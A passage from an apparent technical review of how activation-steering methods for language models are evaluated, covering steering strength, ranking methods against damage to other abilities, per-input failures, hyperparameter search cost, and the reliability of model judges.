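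| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who tried only strength 1 would conclude that the vector does nothing, and one who tried only strength 5 would conclude that it ruins the answers. Strengths 2 and 3 have the same score, but the answer at strength 2 is good and only hints at the concept, while the answer at strength 3 expresses it strongly but starts to drift off topic.

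Some published results may also reflect poorly chosen steering strengths. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports that steering with features severely reduced coherence and accuracy, but it tested only one strength and acknowledges that a lower one might have done less harm. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) found that three steering methods worked on base models, which only continue text, but had little effect on versions trained to follow instructions. Strengths that were too low may explain part of this failure, since AxBench reports some success in steering instruction-following models, and Macocco and colleagues recommend testing a range of settings for each model.

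The settings that best express a concept can also do the most damage to the text. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steered a model's prose between calm and stormy, with strengths from 0.05 to 0.5 of the hidden state's norm. Steering worked best in the middle layers at moderate to high strengths, but coherence fell as strength rose. Making calm prose stormy was easier than the reverse.

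### Four ways to compare methods

AxBench chooses the best strength for each method on one set of requests and scores it on fresh ones. This is necessary because the best of many settings can look good by luck alone. Suppose a useless vector succeeds on 20% of questions whatever the setting, and someone tries 224 settings on the same 20 questions. If the results are independent, the best setting will show a success rate of 45% or more about nine times out of ten. *Where Steering Signals Come From* reports the best score over its grid of settings, which is a reasonable way to estimate what a vector could do but favors methods with many settings to try. AxBench can instead underestimate a method, because it chooses among 14 strengths using only five requests and will sometimes pick a poor one. Written prompts avoid this problem because they have no strength to tune.

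A second approach holds text quality at a set level and compares how strongly the text expresses the concept. *Steer Like the LLM* did this for personality traits, using the coherence of prompted answers as the set level. The level chosen can change which method scores higher, as in this invented comparison of two vectors.

| Strength | Vector A: concept | Vector A: coherence | Vector B: concept | Vector B: coherence |
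|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 95 | 40 | 90 |
| 2 | 50 | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 55 | 70 | 80 | 50 |

At equal strength, B always looks better. At a coherence of 90, A wins by 50 to 40, and at a coherence of 70, B wins by 70 to 55. Although the winner depends on the coherence level, matching on coherence is much better than matching on strength, which depends on the length of each vector. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) compares several methods by the angle they rotate the hidden state. That puts rotations on one scale, but equal rotations in different directions can do very different amounts of harm.

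Another option is to limit how much ability a model may lose and compare how well each method steers within that limit. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) measures ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and with the model's perplexity on Wikipedia sentences. The goal was to stop Gemma-3-4B from writing about seven concepts, including football and clouds. An earlier method, CAST, cut the concepts to 64.7% of their usual presence. Adding a rule that steers only the numbers in the hidden state that currently look like the unwanted concept cut them to 49.5%. The two versions scored 0.583 and 0.582 on MMLU, against 0.586 without steering, so the rule improved steering with almost no further loss on the exam. However, a model can keep its exam score while its longer answers become incoherent, and a limit based on these measures may not catch that.

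The fourth way is to plot the whole curve of concept grade against damage. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* for 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models. They averaged damage over eleven measures, including fluency, relevance, school maths, general knowledge and social bias. A damage score of 0.10 means that the measures fell by an average of ten percent of their range.

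Counting damage changed the ranking. PSR at all layers beats a written prompt on the AxBench score, as it did in earlier work. On the larger Gemma it raised the concept grade by 1.30 points out of 2, but its damage score was 0.12. No steering method on either model reached a higher concept grade than the prompt without doing more damage. On the smaller Gemma, a 50-concept subset suggests that losses in fluency and relevance account for only about a quarter of PSR's total damage, and the AxBench score doesn't measure the rest. Weighting the eleven measures equally is also a choice, and it may not suit every use. Someone who needs a chatty assistant, for example, may not care about its maths.

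The task can also reverse the ranking of methods. Macocco and colleagues found that prompts and fine-tuning worked better than steering for adding a concept, but worse than all three steering methods for making a model's text less toxic. In the RePS experiments, however, prompts that forbade a concept beat steering vectors on every model. The results probably disagree because Macocco and colleagues used simple prompts, mostly small models, and test inputs designed to provoke toxic text.

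### Damage to other abilities

Estimates of how much steering damages a model's general abilities range from negligible to severe. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that early work found a loss of only a couple of points on MMLU at strengths of 1 and −1. In the PrOSV experiments, full steering left the models almost unable to solve maths problems. These results came from different strengths and different tests. A maths solution takes hundreds of tokens and one bad step can spoil it, whereas a multiple-choice question needs only one token.

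The loss on a given test also depends on the steering method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty and compassion. One method kept the MMLU score within about three points of the unsteered model's at every strength. Another lowered it by 16 points when steering for honesty but did little harm when steering for compassion. The second method steers only tokens whose hidden states fall on the wrong side of a classifier's boundary. For honesty, neutral tokens fell on the wrong side, so the method kept correcting text that needed no correction.

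Yang and colleagues found that weak steering occasionally improves scores on unrelated tasks, but reversing the vectors removed these gains or turned them into losses. If small disturbances helped in general, the gains would have remained after the reversal. The concept directions therefore seem to overlap with directions that matter for other tasks, which would also explain why stronger steering harms those tasks.

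### Inputs that move the wrong way

An average can hide inputs on which a vector does the opposite of what it should. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for these with 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's personality and views. Let y⁺ be the answer that fits the target behaviour and y⁻ the other. For each question they computed

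m = (raw score of y⁺) − (raw score of y⁻)

with and without a difference-of-means vector. If steering changes m by +3, +2, +1, −0.5 and −1 on five questions, the average change is +0.9, yet two of the five moved the wrong way. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average change was positive, but about a third of all questions moved the wrong way. The share ran from 3% in the best set to 50% in the worst, where steering was as likely to hurt as to help. Moving the wrong way doesn't always change the answer, since a model that strongly prefers y⁺ can lose a little and still choose it.

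Braun and colleagues built steering vectors in seven ways, with and without instructions and worked examples, but no method clearly beat the others. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07. Results depended far more on the set of questions used. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier findings that steering some concepts has the opposite of the intended effect, and that biases in the data account for much of the apparent success on individual inputs. For example, if the answer that fits the behaviour is usually "Yes", a vector could succeed by making the model agree with everything.

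Some of these failures can be predicted before steering. Each pair of answers gives one difference between hidden states, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Braun and colleagues found that vectors work better when the individual differences point the same way. For example, the differences (4, 3) and (−3, 4) are at right angles, and their average, (0.5, 3.5), represents neither well. Bhattarai and Alhanai found that the ratio of the squared mean difference to the variance correlated at 0.76 with steering success. To check whether this only reflected easy datasets or good layers, they held each constant in turn, and the correlation was still 0.74. In artificial data with a known concept direction, the ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the difference of means recovered that direction.

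A correlation of 0.76 leaves over 40% of the variation unexplained. Both studies also used multiple-choice questions, so neither shows that the steered model writes well. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), which tests steering under altered conditions, describes a case where the shift in hidden states stayed consistent but the behaviour failed. Agreement between the differences is a good way to predict trouble, but a less reliable way to predict success.

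Vectors can also lose their effect on unfamiliar prompts. Yang and colleagues trained methods on the AxBench concepts and tested them on requests in English and four other languages. The table shows changes in grades, on a scale from 0 to 2, relative to the unsteered Gemma-2-2B. The last column gives the share of the English gain in overall score that remained in the other languages.

| | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages | Overall gain kept |
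|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| PSR, all layers | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 57% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 43% |

The answers usually still expressed the concept, but scored lower because they strayed further from the question. With FLAS, however, the concept gain fell by more than half. HyperSteer was trained on similar data and kept its gain, so the language of the training texts can't be the whole reason for FLAS's drop.

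### The cost of finding a good setting

Each setting requires a batch of answers and a batch of judgements. AxBench needs 500 × 10 × 14 = 70,000 answers for one method at one layer. Each answer gets three grades, for a total of 210,000 judgements. The Typhoon experiment combined 28 layers with 8 strengths, giving 224 settings for one pair of opposites, and kept eight of them.

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched for a layer and strength using at most 50 trials. The search covered all layers and nine strengths, which would give 288 combinations in a 32-layer model. An optimiser chose each new setting based on earlier results, and a model judge scored the steered answers. For some concepts, many neighbouring settings worked, but for others, a small change in layer or strength ruined the result.

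Before steering, Robertson and colleagues also ranked the layers by how well the differences between contrasting prompts agreed at the last prompt token. When they searched only the 15 best layers, they needed 39.8% fewer trials on average to reach 95% of the best score in a run. A search that never finds a good setting can also do well on this measure, because its target is low, but on their example model the final scores stayed about the same.

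Concepts whose direction changed from question to question took longer to tune (a correlation of 0.44) and ended with lower scores (−0.46). Each correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Robertson and colleagues conclude that a useful vector often exists for concepts that look impossible to steer, and that tests at one fixed layer make a direction seem missing when it only takes a lot of computation to find.

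The token a steering vector is built from matters as much as the layer. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, built vectors for 512 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B from the hidden states at one of four tokens that end every chat prompt. No single token was best for every type of concept. Vectors from the marker that closes the assistant's header could steer 10.3% of fears and 99.0% of moods, while vectors from the marker that opens it could steer 74.5% of fears and 72.5% of moods.

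Choosing one of four tokens at each of 32 layers gives 4³², or about 10¹⁹, combinations, which is too many to test. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead chose, at each layer, the token that had the highest attention to the part of the prompt that brought out the concept. This let them steer 78.2% of concepts, up from 49.3% with the token used in earlier work. Further changes to the method raised the share to about 95%. They used the same 512 concepts throughout, so a new set would be a stricter test.

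The source texts have a similar effect. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, vectors from the last token of an instruction succeeded 47.6% of the time on average, while vectors averaged over example answers succeeded 19.8% of the time. Both kinds were added in the same way. A failed vector is therefore weak evidence that a concept can't be steered, unless the search also tried different sources for the vector.

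### How far to trust the judge

Most of these results depend on a language model's grades. Macocco and colleagues compared such a judge, a 32-billion-parameter open model, with their own grades on 1,200 steered texts. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here p is the share of items on which two graders agree, and e is the share on which they would agree by chance. For grades from 0 to 2, the version the researchers used also counts a near miss as partial agreement. Kappa was 0.78 for the concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for relevance. Agreement among the researchers themselves was 0.82 on a small shared set.

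The judge's mistakes on relevance were mostly lenient. It gave 2 to 176 texts that a person scored 1, often when the text only expanded on the wording of the request. Unlike random mistakes, leniency does not average out over hundreds of concepts. If GPT-4o-mini is lenient in the same way, AxBench overrates methods that bring in the concept strongly and drift from the question, which is how PSR beats a written prompt.

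Other checks also found judges more reliable about content than about quality. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), which steers models that refine a whole text over several passes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with people on sentiment in 99% of 100 texts, on topic in 97%, on formality in 89% and on fluency in 73%. The two human annotators agreed with each other on fluency only 66% of the time, so 73% may be as good as can be expected. The judge was right on nearly all formal texts but only 55% of informal ones, so the 89% for formality overstates how well it recognizes informal text.

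A judge can also be less accurate when steering is weak. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) had 15 people rate the quality of analogies in texts from three models. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.81 for Qwen but only 0.50 for Llama. Steering had changed Llama little, and small differences between texts are hard for anyone to rank. *MetaSteer* reports an agreement of about 0.70 between GPT-4o-mini and a human, but with only one annotator and 50 texts.

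The wording of the judge's instructions may matter as much as the choice of judge. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) asked a judge to choose between corrected and uncorrected steering on 50 items. The judge preferred the corrected form in 40%, 48% or 66% of cases, depending on which of three phrasings it received. In a larger comparison, two judges from different companies agreed on 59.2% of items, with a kappa of 0.38 and about 34% agreement expected by chance. The overall result was more consistent, with both judges favouring the correction for three of the four steering methods. Model judges are reasonable for detecting large gaps between methods but unreliable for gaps of a few points.

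Rule checks avoid the problem of wording. A script that counts sentences or commas returns the same result every time, and a language detector is nearly as consistent. Rule checks work only for concepts that a rule can capture, and repetitive text can easily pass them.

For topics, Macocco and colleagues tested a substitute for the judge that needs little computation: it compares a numerical summary of the text with one of the concept's name. When scores were averaged within each combination of model and method, the substitute had a 0.97 correlation with the judge's concept grade. But both gave high scores to texts that just repeated the concept, so their agreement doesn't show that either measures good steering.

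Perplexity, the usual check on fluency, had no correlation with the judge's fluency grade. One steered model wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over, which is easy to predict and so has low perplexity. A fine-tuned model wrote of "the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer", which is fluent but hard to predict. The share of distinct words in a text had a correlation of 0.81 with the judge's grade. DisCup and the soft-prompt experiments of Ajwani and colleagues both relied on perplexity, though DisCup also had human ratings and the soft-prompt experiments also counted distinct words.

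Fluency cannot be judged reliably for some concepts. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) left punctuation out of its human study because a text successfully steered towards semicolons, for example, looks broken. Raters in the study first scored the fluency of the answer alone, then saw the request, and learned the concept last, because knowing it could make an odd text seem more sensible.

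AxBench uses GPT-4o-mini both to write the training answers and prompts and to grade the results. Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 for the writing and kept GPT-4o-mini only as the grader. PSR still beat the written prompt on the AxBench score, so its lead doesn't come from imitating the grader's style.

### Controls for a sound test

Any comparison of methods needs two controls, the unsteered model and a random vector, as suggested earlier for vectors made with an oracle. Yang and colleagues subtract the unsteered score separately for each language, because the model may be worse at Korean than at English.

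Steering methods should also be compared with a plain prompt, and the prompt's quality matters because a method could beat a fixed template but lose to a prompt tailored to the concept. On Gemma-2-2B, prompts that a language model wrote for each concept raised the concept grade by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11. A fixed template filled in with the concept's name raised the grade by 0.77 and lowered relevance by 0.30.

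To make a random vector, Yang and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training texts and took the difference of means as usual. The resulting vector is built from the model's own states but carries no information about the concept. It is harder to beat than pure noise, which may point in directions that have little effect on the model. The random vector should get the same search over settings as the real one. Otherwise, the real vector scores higher partly because more settings were tried for it.

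The final scores should come from requests that were not used to build the vector or choose its strength, and some should differ in form from the training requests. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* notes that small rephrasings often weaken a vector's effect. A second judge should also regrade the same answers. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, the main pattern held when a second model regraded all the answers, which makes the large differences between source texts much more credible.

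### Written prompts, soft prompts and vectors

The table sets out the practical differences, with the vector entries covering both differences of means and vectors from gradient descent.

| | Written prompt | Soft prompt | Hidden-state vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed to find it | text in and out | gradients, or output probabilities for a slower search | hidden states, and gradients if optimised |
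| Access needed to use it | any chat window | a model that accepts vectors as input | software that alters hidden states |
| Computing cost to find it | very low if someone writes it, high for a token search | one training run per task | two averages or a training run, plus the search over layer and strength |
| Computing cost per answer | extra tokens to read | extra positions to read | one addition at each steered token |
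| Adjustable strength | only by rewording | none built in | yes, by changing one number |
| Readability | clear, unless a token search produced it | nearest words can mislead | known only from its effects |
| Robustness | carries over to new languages and often to other models | poor transfer, even between similar models | fixed to one model, and some inputs move the wrong way |

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods that act on a model's internals, recommends adding vectors when low compute use and easy deployment matter most, and changing the weights when control has to be strong and lasting. Changing the weights requires full access to them and much more computing.

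The soft-prompt column has the least evidence behind it. Neither AxBench nor Yang and colleagues' set of 23 methods includes a soft prompt, and most soft-prompt experiments measure classification accuracy, not open-ended writing.
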